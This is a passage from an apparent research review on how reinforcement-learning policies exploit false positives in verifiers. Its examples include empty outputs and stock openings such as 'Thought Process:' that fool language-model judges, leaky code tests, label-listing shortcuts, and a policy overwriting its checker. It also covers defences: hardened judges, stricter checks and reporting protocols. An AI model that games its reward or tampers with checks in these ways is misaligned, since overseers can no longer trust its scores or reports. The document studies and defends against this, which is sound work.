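The weight w of a prompt is the probability that the policy gives answer h to that prompt, multiplied by how strongly a change in that probability affects the prompt in question. If all the weights are equal, u_eff is the share of prompts that accept h, which Li and colleagues call its universality. But if the policy gives answer h mostly on prompts that accept it, u_eff can be much higher. In the example above, if the policy answers "23" 10% of the time on the four accepting problems and 1% of the time on the other six, u_eff is 0.40/0.46, or 87%, although the universality is 40%.

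The condition does not include the verifier's false-positive rate, so a verifier could accept several more wrong answers on each prompt without changing the direction in which training pushes h.

The condition assumes the same pass rate on every prompt and covers only how training on h changes the likelihood of h, although training on other answers changes it too. Li and colleagues compared the condition's predictions with the exact effect of other prompts in their small model. It predicted the right direction for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts, and the omitted effects were about as large as the one it describes.

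Larger language models also represent different prompts similarly. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found that the internal representations of different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Because of this similarity, one part of each training update raises the rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. Another part can differ between contexts, so rewarding a token on one prompt does not necessarily raise it on all others.

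### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested their account on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered each problem with one of the 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string per problem, so its false-positive rate was always 1 in 99. The researchers varied how many problems shared a wrong string, from none to all 64.

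Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on examples that made it good at some problems and poor at others. About 3% of these examples contained wrong strings that the verifier accepts, so the model already produced them occasionally. Its accuracy was 44.1%, and its hack fraction (the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over problems) was 0.128.

After 400 training steps, the hack fraction averaged 0.025 over ten runs when each problem had its own wrong string and 0.160 when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. Training had therefore largely removed the errors specific to one problem, but not the shared error.

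The average of 0.160 is weak evidence that training amplified the shared error, because the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value. Li and colleagues had used the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward close to its maximum, and larger learning rates gave a clearer result. The table shows the change in the hack fraction at four learning rates. For comparison, they trained a policy with separate parameters for each problem.

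| Learning rate | Shared parameters, 64 different strings | Shared parameters, one string | Separate parameters, 64 different strings | Separate parameters, one string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | +0.110 | +0.116 |

With shared parameters, the hack fraction always ended higher when all problems accepted the same string. Whether it rose above its starting value depended on the learning rate. With separate parameters, the number of problems sharing a string made almost no difference. Larger steps still raised the hack fraction there, so part of the increase at high learning rates is unrelated to sharing.

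A developer would not have noticed this from the verifier's reward. When the verifier accepted one string on every prompt, its reward was 1.000 at each of the three larger learning rates, although the change in the hack fraction ranged from +0.028 to +0.869.

The policy with separate parameters was a simple table of probabilities, so its design could have affected the comparison. Li and colleagues therefore also made 64 copies of the trained transformer and trained each on a single problem. The effect of universality disappeared again. When the same string was accepted on every problem, the copies' hack fraction fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

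Other training methods gave a similar pattern. With GRPO, the hack fraction fell by 0.103 when each problem had its own string and rose by 0.663 when they all shared one. It rose instead of falling once about 27% of problems shared a string. In another set of runs, Li and colleagues varied both universality and the false-positive rate eightfold. Universality explained 43% of the variation in how the odds of a wrong answer changed, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

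### Where the starting model makes its mistakes

In the main experiment, the initial training examples included the wrong strings that the verifier would later accept. This made the starting model more likely to produce each string on the problems where it would be accepted. When a string was accepted on a quarter of the problems, those problems held about 68% of the starting model's total probability for that string.

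To separate the verifier's errors from the model's own habits, Li and colleagues trained another starting model that gave the same wrong string about equally often on every problem. They then varied only the problems on which the verifier accepted it. Training suppressed the string even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems. The condition predicts this, since u_eff was then close to the universality and the pass rate soon exceeded it. When the verifier accepted the string on every problem, the result was unclear at the usual learning rate, but the hack fraction rose by 0.439 at the next higher rate.

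A drift penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model's mix of answers, which can lower accuracy. When each problem had its own wrong string, a penalty of β = 0.3 prevented training from suppressing these errors. Accuracy was 82.1% with the penalty and 97.8% without it.

### Two repairs of equal size

Li and colleagues then started with a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one specific to that problem. One repair removed the shared string, and the other removed all the problem-specific strings. Each eliminated 64 wrongly accepted problem-answer pairs, so the two repairs would score the same in an audit that counted errors.

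At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared string and 90.9% after removing the specific strings. At 0.003, the average gap grew to 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so it did not show the difference in accuracy.

A policy with separate parameters also did 6 points better when the shared string was removed, because the starting model did not produce the two kinds of string equally often. Most of the 38-point gap therefore seems to come from sharing, but most of the 8-point gap at the lower learning rate may come from this difference in starting frequency.

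The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a language model. Every answer was two digits long, and the researchers taught the model the wrong answers in advance. In longer answers, the same mistake can be worded in many ways, so it is harder to decide which outputs count as the same error.

### Leaky tests for code

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines false positives in a real verifier. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass them. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 problems with two different rewards, one for passing the original tests and one for passing the added tests. Each reward had five runs of 400 steps, without a drift penalty.

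The original tests gave an average training reward 8.37 percentage points higher. But on 292 new problems, scored with additional tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points less accurate. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Still, both models had improved by only about 2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the leaky original tests reduced the improvement by up to a third.

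The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Training had opportunities to reinforce them, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. In those groups, only programs that failed the additional tests received positive advantages.

Most of these errors appear to have come from the starting model. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. Problems with a higher share tended to produce more false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang also examined the untrained models' false positives on 11 problems with persistent errors. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among false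 positives before training as after.

The 14.5% and 15.2% figures overstate how much wrong code earned a reward. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded false positives and confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.6% of them. Many of the others failed because of faulty additional tests, inputs that the problem did not allow, or time limits. The original tests therefore accepted less wrong code than it first appeared, which may partly explain why they did so little harm.

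False positives also did not increase in two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families, or in new runs of 800 steps. The longer DeepSeek-Coder runs could have detected a modest increase, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

Gupta and Joshi classify Zhang's false positives as errors tied to particular inputs, which a policy cannot trigger at will. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem will usually fail the tests for another. Li and colleagues suggest that this low universality may explain why training did not amplify the errors. But in their own experiment, training suppressed such errors at moderate learning rates, while Zhang found that they mostly persisted. Nobody has estimated u_eff for Zhang's models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

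*Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, lets the policy overwrite the program that checks its answers, a trick that works on every problem. A small number of examples of this trick in earlier training, about 1% according to Li and colleagues, was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

Reward hacking depends on the model as well as the verifier. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to learn reward hacking and suspect that these models do not readily generalize it from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more easily in supervised fine-tuning experiments.

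### Checks that ignore the prompt

No published experiment has measured universality for a Bloom filter, so its role in corpus-wide checks is an inference. A filter that tests whether a phrase is in Wikipedia gives the same result whatever the question is. Every phrase it accepts, including stock phrases and hash false positives, is therefore accepted on every prompt and has a universality of 1. Training would lack the downward push that removed scattered errors from the multiplication model, and adding more varied questions would not restore it.

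When a reward compares each answer with the reference for its prompt, a phrase that matches one reference by chance will usually not match others, but a common n-gram such as "on a" can match many. This may be why captioning models learned endings that worked for many photographs rather than accidental matches with particular captions.

The condition does not transfer directly to a score that gives partial credit, such as QUIP, where an accepted phrase raises the score only if it matches more densely than the text it replaces. A trigger that works on every prompt also isn't necessarily harmful, since the rare trigger "let me verify" did so and caused little harm. A hash false positive works on as many prompts as a stock phrase, but the policy is much less likely to write it.

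## Real verifiers exploited during training

Developers often use a language model as the verifier when correct answers can look very different from the reference answer. This judge receives the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, and outputs "yes" or "no", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. It only has to compare two answers, which seems easy.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which such a judge failed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then tested the trained policy on 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases, its entire answer was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar announcements that a solution would follow. The judge marked about 90% of these answers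 correct.

Solutions written by language models often begin with a stock opening like this, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. By the condition in *Wrong the Same Way*, an opening that passes on about 90% of prompts would keep becoming more common until the policy's pass rate reached about 90%. This explanation is an inference, and the collapse was not inevitable, since Zhao and colleagues also show a run without it.

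### Judges that accept empty openings

Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten strings with no content as complete answers to questions from five benchmarks. Some strings were punctuation or a blank space, and the others were stock openings in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of string and benchmark. The last column shows each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

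| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted these strings more than four times as often. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge treats empty ones. A low average acceptance rate can also mislead, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a small model fine-tuned to check answers, had a fairly low average but accepted one opening on 87% of competition mathematics problems.

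In the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 to 14 billion, which had a low false-positive rate and good agreement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's answer.

Their main evidence comes from removing the question from the judge's prompt. This reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a general-reasoning benchmark, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

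Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Training a judge on truncated answers

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically restate the task without solving anything, so they labeled them all as incorrect. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary judgments from earlier work and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

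The new judge accepted the ten test strings in 0.1% of cases on average and 2.9% at worst, although none were in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

Most of the improvement may have come from the ordinary judgments. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model without fine-tuning. Adding the truncated answers made the clearest difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

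Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed sets of answers. They did not train a policy against it, so their results do not show whether a policy would find other strings that the judge accepts.

### Collapse onto empty outputs

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested a hardened judge during training. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the judge was Qwen3-30B. In each run, the policy trained on 500 mathematics problems for 500 steps of GRPO and wrote 8,000 answers. A separate program counted an answer the judge accepted as a false positive if it contained neither the reference answer nor a number equal to it.

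With the original judge, five of ten runs collapsed, meaning they had at least 200 false positives by the researchers' definition. That threshold is only 2.5% of a run's answers, so some of these runs may have failed much less severely than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. The median was 168 false positives, but a few bad runs raised the average to 655. On grade-school problems, three of ten runs collapsed. In the worst, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 answers, and only 7.3% of the rewarded answers were correct.

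Across both sets of problems, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. Some of the others imitated the standard text that frames a chatbot conversation. Empty outputs are easy for a policy to find and repeat because it can produce one with a single token that ends the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the collapsed runs settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

Li, Wu and Liu then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half combined realistic wrong answers with strings known to fool judges, some alone and some inside plausible solutions. They repeated the training runs with the fine-tuned judge.

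| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Average false positives | Share of rewarded answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | Original | 5 of 10 | 655 | 52.5% |
| Harder mathematics | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 42 | 87.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Original | 3 of 10 | 665 | 78.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 27 | 96.7% |

False positives on empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74 across all the runs. The researchers say their collection of strings did not include empty outputs, so the judge seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers.

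Even after hardening, answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten runs on harder problems, and one grade-school run ended with empty outputs even though the judge had wrongly accepted only 68 answers. A policy that produces empty answers may be stuck, because a group of them provides no training signal when the judge rejects them all.

The hardened judge still has false positives. Li, Wu and Liu collected 3,954 new strings and tried them on four hardened judges. At least one string passed on 8.75% to 31% of the problems, depending on the judge. For the judge used in training, the figure was 10.25%, while an earlier set of unfamiliar strings had succeeded on only 0.42%. Nobody has tested whether a stronger policy or a longer run would find these remaining errors.

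A larger policy, with seven billion parameters, exploited the original judge less. In three runs, the judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 answers, and none of the runs met the definition of collapse.

### Fixed tests that gave the wrong warning

Two further experiments by Li, Wu and Liu show how poorly tests on fixed strings can predict what happens in training. In such a test, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics, on more than 96% of the problems in each of three mathematics benchmarks. Yet when Omni-Judge supplied the reward for training a half-billion-parameter policy, the policy did not collapse. It never wrote the strings that Omni-Judge accepts, and the judge correctly rejected its empty and garbled answers.

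General-Verifier looked like the safest judge in the same test, with a false-positive rate below 4% on every benchmark. All five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 answers in each run were false positives. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and when the policy's solution stopped before reaching an answer, it generated an answer and then approved it. The fixed strings used in the test did not include unfinished solutions.

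The two studies also report different results for this judge. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted one stock opening as correct on 87% of competition problems, while Li, Wu and Liu report a false-positive rate of zero for the same set of ten strings on that benchmark. The studies may have used different prompts or read the judge's verdicts differently. A judge's false-positive rate depends on its prompt and settings, so a developer who changes those needs to measure the rate again.

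### Rules that reject and judges that accept

Judges became popular because programs with handwritten rules miss many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of verifier on answers to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. These verdicts agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples.

When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, it was right at least about 99% of the time. But it could reject an angle of 45° when the reference was π/4, or a binomial coefficient written out as a fraction. On the hardest set of mathematics problems, one checker accepted only 78% of correct answers. On general science questions, three checkers accepted between 35% and 58%. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to compare.

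Judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model.

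Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds by having a judge review only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid, with either General-Verifier or a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned as the judge. The table shows each run's best test score. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score comes from one set of graduate-level questions.

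| Training questions | Before training | Rules only | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-Verifier improved on the rules in all three cases, and the researchers found no sign of hacking. Li, Wu and Liu, by contrast, observed five collapses with the same judge. In the hybrid, the judge received an extracted final answer instead of a whole solution, and the policy was 14 times as large. Either difference might explain the result.

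The policies exploited the fine-tuned judge. On the DeepScaleR problems, the judge's reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the oracle reward, based on GPT-4o, fell steeply. Most of the accepted answers were a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Test accuracy then collapsed, though this is only partly visible in the table, which shows the best score in each run. On the science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and even the best model scored slightly below the starting model.

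In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only an opening brace. The judge treated the brace as a set containing the number 0.3 and marked the two answers equivalent. It supplied the missing answer itself, as General-Verifier did with the unfinished solutions it approved.

Fine-tuning had made this judge more accurate on ordinary answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its "yes" verdicts were right 73% of the time, up from 68%. But it had also become easier to fool, with the average success rate across 13 kinds of deceptive answer rising from 12.3% to 18.8%.

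Without fine-tuning, the same judge raised the DeepScaleR score to 57.3. The policy did not exploit the judge, even though single symbols fooled it in 23.6% of tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the judge's errors. A training run without exploitation therefore does not establish that a judge is safe to use with a stronger policy.

Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a model fine-tuned to output a verdict without writing any reasoning. Deceptive answers fooled its three-billion-parameter version only 0.4% of the time. In a training run of 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward at every step they report. They argue that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunities to mislead a judge.

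The lack of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because policies also exploited two judges that gave one-word verdicts: the Qwen2.5-72B judge of Zhao and colleagues and the original Qwen3-30B judge of Li, Wu and Liu. Specialized training may matter more. The evidence for xVerify comes from a single run.

### A correct check of the wrong property

A verifier can also be a simple program that makes no mistakes about what it tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a general rule that explains the labels. The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks whether it predicts every label correctly.

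For example, suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But the model can also write "train 0 is eastbound". This labels both trains correctly, so it passes, although it is not a rule and would be useless for a third train.

Helff and colleagues built a stricter check that renames the trains and cars and changes nothing else. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the original check and fails the stricter one is a shortcut.

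Among models already in use, GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, including 74% of the hardest quarter, while GPT-5 did so on only four. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. At the higher settings, it also solved many more of the hardest puzzles without shortcuts.

Some answers phrased the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has one of these cars", followed by the cars' names. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for a rule, and this form looks like one.

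Models without this kind of reinforcement learning, such as GPT-4o, took no shortcuts. This is weak evidence that the training causes shortcuts, since the models differ in many other ways and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three OLMo models trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo 3.1, had more of this training than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts.

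Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence in a training experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original check as the reward and the other with the stricter check. They scored both copies with both checks throughout. In the run with the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the stricter one leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the stricter check, the gap stayed close to zero.

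The two runs differed only in the reward, so the original check very likely caused the shortcuts. The experiment covers one model and one type of puzzle. The stricter check works because a program can rename trains without changing the problem, and other tasks may have no such simple transformation.

### Comparison with n-gram and hash checks

These judges and programs stayed the same while the policy changed, as a Bloom filter or an overlap score does. Each therefore already had a set of outputs it would wrongly accept when training began, and the policy could find them by sampling. A judge that samples its reasoning may give different verdicts on the same answer, but it still tends to accept the same kinds of answer. No study has compared judges with text filters directly, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

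Like the boilerplate endings that captioning models learned, stock openings were easy for the policy to write, and the verifier rewarded them on many prompts. A phrase that passes only because of a hash collision stops passing if one word changes, but a judge often accepts similar strings, so a policy can reach a judge's false positives from many starting points. When Zhao and colleagues tried six strings that resembled their stock openings, GPT-4o accepted them on 26.3% of grade-school problems on average.

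The form of the reward affects what the policy learns. If a judge gives full marks for an opening alone, the policy doesn't need to write the rest of the answer, so outputs shrink. An overlap score gives nothing for an empty output and a little more for each match, so it tends to encourage extra words. It is therefore more likely to make the policy add a stock phrase or a collision to an answer than replace the answer with it. In the experiments with planted triggers, "Certainly" was added to answers in this way, while "python" replaced them.

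The shortcut in the train puzzles is a method, whereas the stock openings and caption fragments are phrases. Each list names the trains in its own puzzle, so a developer who looked for phrases that became more common during training could find the openings and fragments but might miss the lists.

Developers can also remove some of these errors more completely than others. An exact search of the corpus eliminates hash collisions, and renaming the trains exposes every answer that depends on their names. But developers use a judge because they have no exact test for whether two answers mean the same thing. They can train the judge to reject the false positives they have found, but they have no formula, like the one for a Bloom filter, to calculate how many remain.

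## Design principles and the evidence for them

The table compares eleven checks that researchers attacked or used as training rewards.

| Study and check | What the check wrongly rewards | How a policy or attacker can reach it | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naor and Yogev, Bloom filter | Hash false positives | Choosing queries based on earlier answers | Deliberate attack, no training | Without a key, an attacker can find new ones; with a key, only by chance |
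| Zhang and colleagues, Bloom filter over Wikipedia | Stock phrases and a few hash false positives | Writing common phrases | One round of preference optimization | Matches rose from 34.9% to 54.5%; the share from stock phrases is unknown |
| Guo and colleagues, CIDEr | Boilerplate endings | Sampling a few by chance | Many passes of reinforcement learning | 46% of one model's captions ended in fragments |
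| Chang and colleagues, BLEU | Boilerplate n-grams | Writing common phrases | One pass, 40,000 answers | Quality close to that of training with a reward model |
| Tang and colleagues, counts of hash codes | Irrelevant changes that look new | Watching enemies move | Reinforcement learning in a game | Score of 1,672, against 5,661 when the code left out enemy positions |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, sufficiency check | Padded explanations | Naming more features | 150 steps | Verifier's score reached 0.940; true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 |
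| Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic check with a planted error | Any answer containing "python" | Using the word more often | 500 steps | Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6% |
| *Wrong the Same Way*, multiplication check | One wrong string on all 64 problems | Repeating a mistake from earlier training | 400 steps | Hack fraction rose by 0.03 or 0.60, depending on the learning rate |
| Chuyifei Zhang, leaky unit tests | Wrong programs for particular problems | Repeating the starting model's mistakes | 400 steps | Accuracy within 0.2 points of training on stricter tests |
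| Zhao and colleagues, language model judge | Openings with no answer | Stopping after a usual opening | Reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions | 94% of outputs were "Thought Process:" |
| Helff and colleagues, train puzzles | Lists of labels instead of rules | Copying labels from the puzzle | About 500 steps | Shortcuts increased after about step 250 |

In most of the training runs that went wrong, the starting model already produced the false positive occasionally or could reach it through a small change, and the same kind of false positive worked on many prompts. The leaky unit tests accepted many wrong programs, but each program passed for only one problem, and accuracy hardly fell. A phrase that collides in a Bloom filter passes on every prompt, but a policy would seldom write it. Stock phrases met both conditions in Quote-Tuning and BLEU training without causing visible damage,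 perhaps because the training was short. The link between these conditions and failure is an inference, since the experiments also differ in model and task.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies of other verifiers that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors usually just delay learning, although they also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a drift penalty. If the policy can learn to trigger a false positive, training may stall or collapse, even when the error is rare at first. Errors tied to particular inputs, which the policy cannot trigger at will, gradually lower accuracy or do little harm.

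Different kinds of error explain why Plesner and colleagues found an imperfect verifier good enough while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, whereas Zhu and Kang trained on wrong reference answers that a model had produced.

The error rate still matters to some extent. In *VerifyBench* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

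The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A developer who tests a faulty verifier only on such a model could miss the harm. The survey also does not cover rewards based on n-gram overlap or corpus filters, so applying its conclusions to them is an inference.

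### Seven principles and their support

In the table, "tested in training" means that researchers trained policies with and without the measure.

| Principle | Support | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Measure hash false positives and uninformative matches separately | Only argued | Marone and Van Durme |
| Add a secret key to the hash | Proved for data structures | Naor and Yogev |
| Repair false positives once found | Proved for data structures; tested in training for judges | Bender and colleagues; Li, Wu and Liu |
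| Reduce the value of boilerplate | Tested in training for some measures, only argued for others | Guo and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| First fix errors that the policy already makes on many prompts | Tested in training, on one very small model | *Wrong the Same Way* |
| Measure errors on the policy's own outputs throughout training, beside an oracle reward | Used to detect hacking in training; as a safeguard, only argued | Gupta and Joshi |
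| Limit optimization pressure | Tested in training for learning rates and drift penalties, with mixed results | *Wrong the Same Way*; Rad and colleagues |

Hash false positives and uninformative matches should be counted separately because they require different fixes. Marone and Van Durme counted hash false positives by searching the corpus, but separating useful quotations from stock phrases requires human judgment or a rule defining which matches are informative. No published report of a training run appears to include both counts.

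A secret key makes new collisions harder to predict, but a phrase that has passed once will pass again. An adaptive filter prevents this repetition, as long as it can check the full set of stored items after each mistake.

Other verifiers need repairs specific to their faults. Hardening a judge greatly reduced its false positives during training, though new strings could still fool it. Faulty tests for code can be cheaper to fix. Gupta and Joshi report that Chuyifei Zhang checked 16 sampled programs per problem and found that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, but nobody has trained a policy on the repaired tasks. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives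 during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Some measures against boilerplate have better evidence than others. CIDEr's rarity weights did not prevent the caption fragments. Restricting the model to attested phrases did, but it lowered the score. Requiring a longer minimum match excludes more stock phrases, but the evidence comes from counting matches in existing text, not from training a model. In Quote-Tuning, length control kept answers from shrinking, but nobody checked whether it affected the use of stock phrases.

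The only support for the choice of corpus is the argument that a real quotation is more useful if readers trust its source. But a trusted source also contains stock phrases.

### Deciding which errors to fix first

In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. *Wrong the Same Way* therefore recommends checking whether the verifier accepts wrong answers that the model already gives across prompts. A developer can compute the relevant quantities, the pass rate and u_eff, from the policy and the verifier's verdicts, but nobody has yet done so for a large language model. For a Bloom filter, this advice would mean prioritizing stock phrases over collisions, though this is again an inference.

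Measuring selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, can also help set priorities. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend doing this before training, and in one case the result correctly indicated that a verifier was safe to train on despite looking risky. The verifier was a language model that read which features an explanation named. At the start of training, its average score was 0.884 while true faithfulness was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. But their audit found a selection error of only 9% and scores that were slightly too low on average. After training, faithfulness was 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 from training on the oracle reward. They ran this test only once.

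Auditing the verifier alone is not enough to predict how much damage training will do, because that also depends on the policy. In another experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, reinforcement learning with the sufficiency verifier lowered a Phi-3.5-mini model's faithfulness by only 0.017, which was within the margin of error. When they first gave the model more supervised training, its starting faithfulness rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and reinforcement learning with the same verifier then lowered it by 0.087. A verifier that seems harmless with a weak policy may therefore need to be tested again with a stronger one.

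### Measuring errors as the policy changes

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rate on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs it receives. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger models. Those answers did not come from reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In that study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria during training. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

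Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make these changes visible. Under the protocol, researchers would identify the verifier's version and settings, including how it extracts the final answer, and separately name the program that grades the final evaluation. They would report the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. If the verifier is a language model, they would also test it with deceptive answers.

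During training, researchers should record an oracle reward alongside the training reward. They should publish results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one, since reporting only the best can hide a later collapse. They should also report how often the policy solves a problem at least once in several attempts, because single-attempt accuracy can rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems. Under the protocol, researchers should not treat entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

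Under the protocol, researchers should evaluate more than one model family on benchmarks newer than the models. They should also do comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, which would expose gains like those in *Spurious Rewards*. The protocol also includes checking the reference answers and releasing the verdicts.

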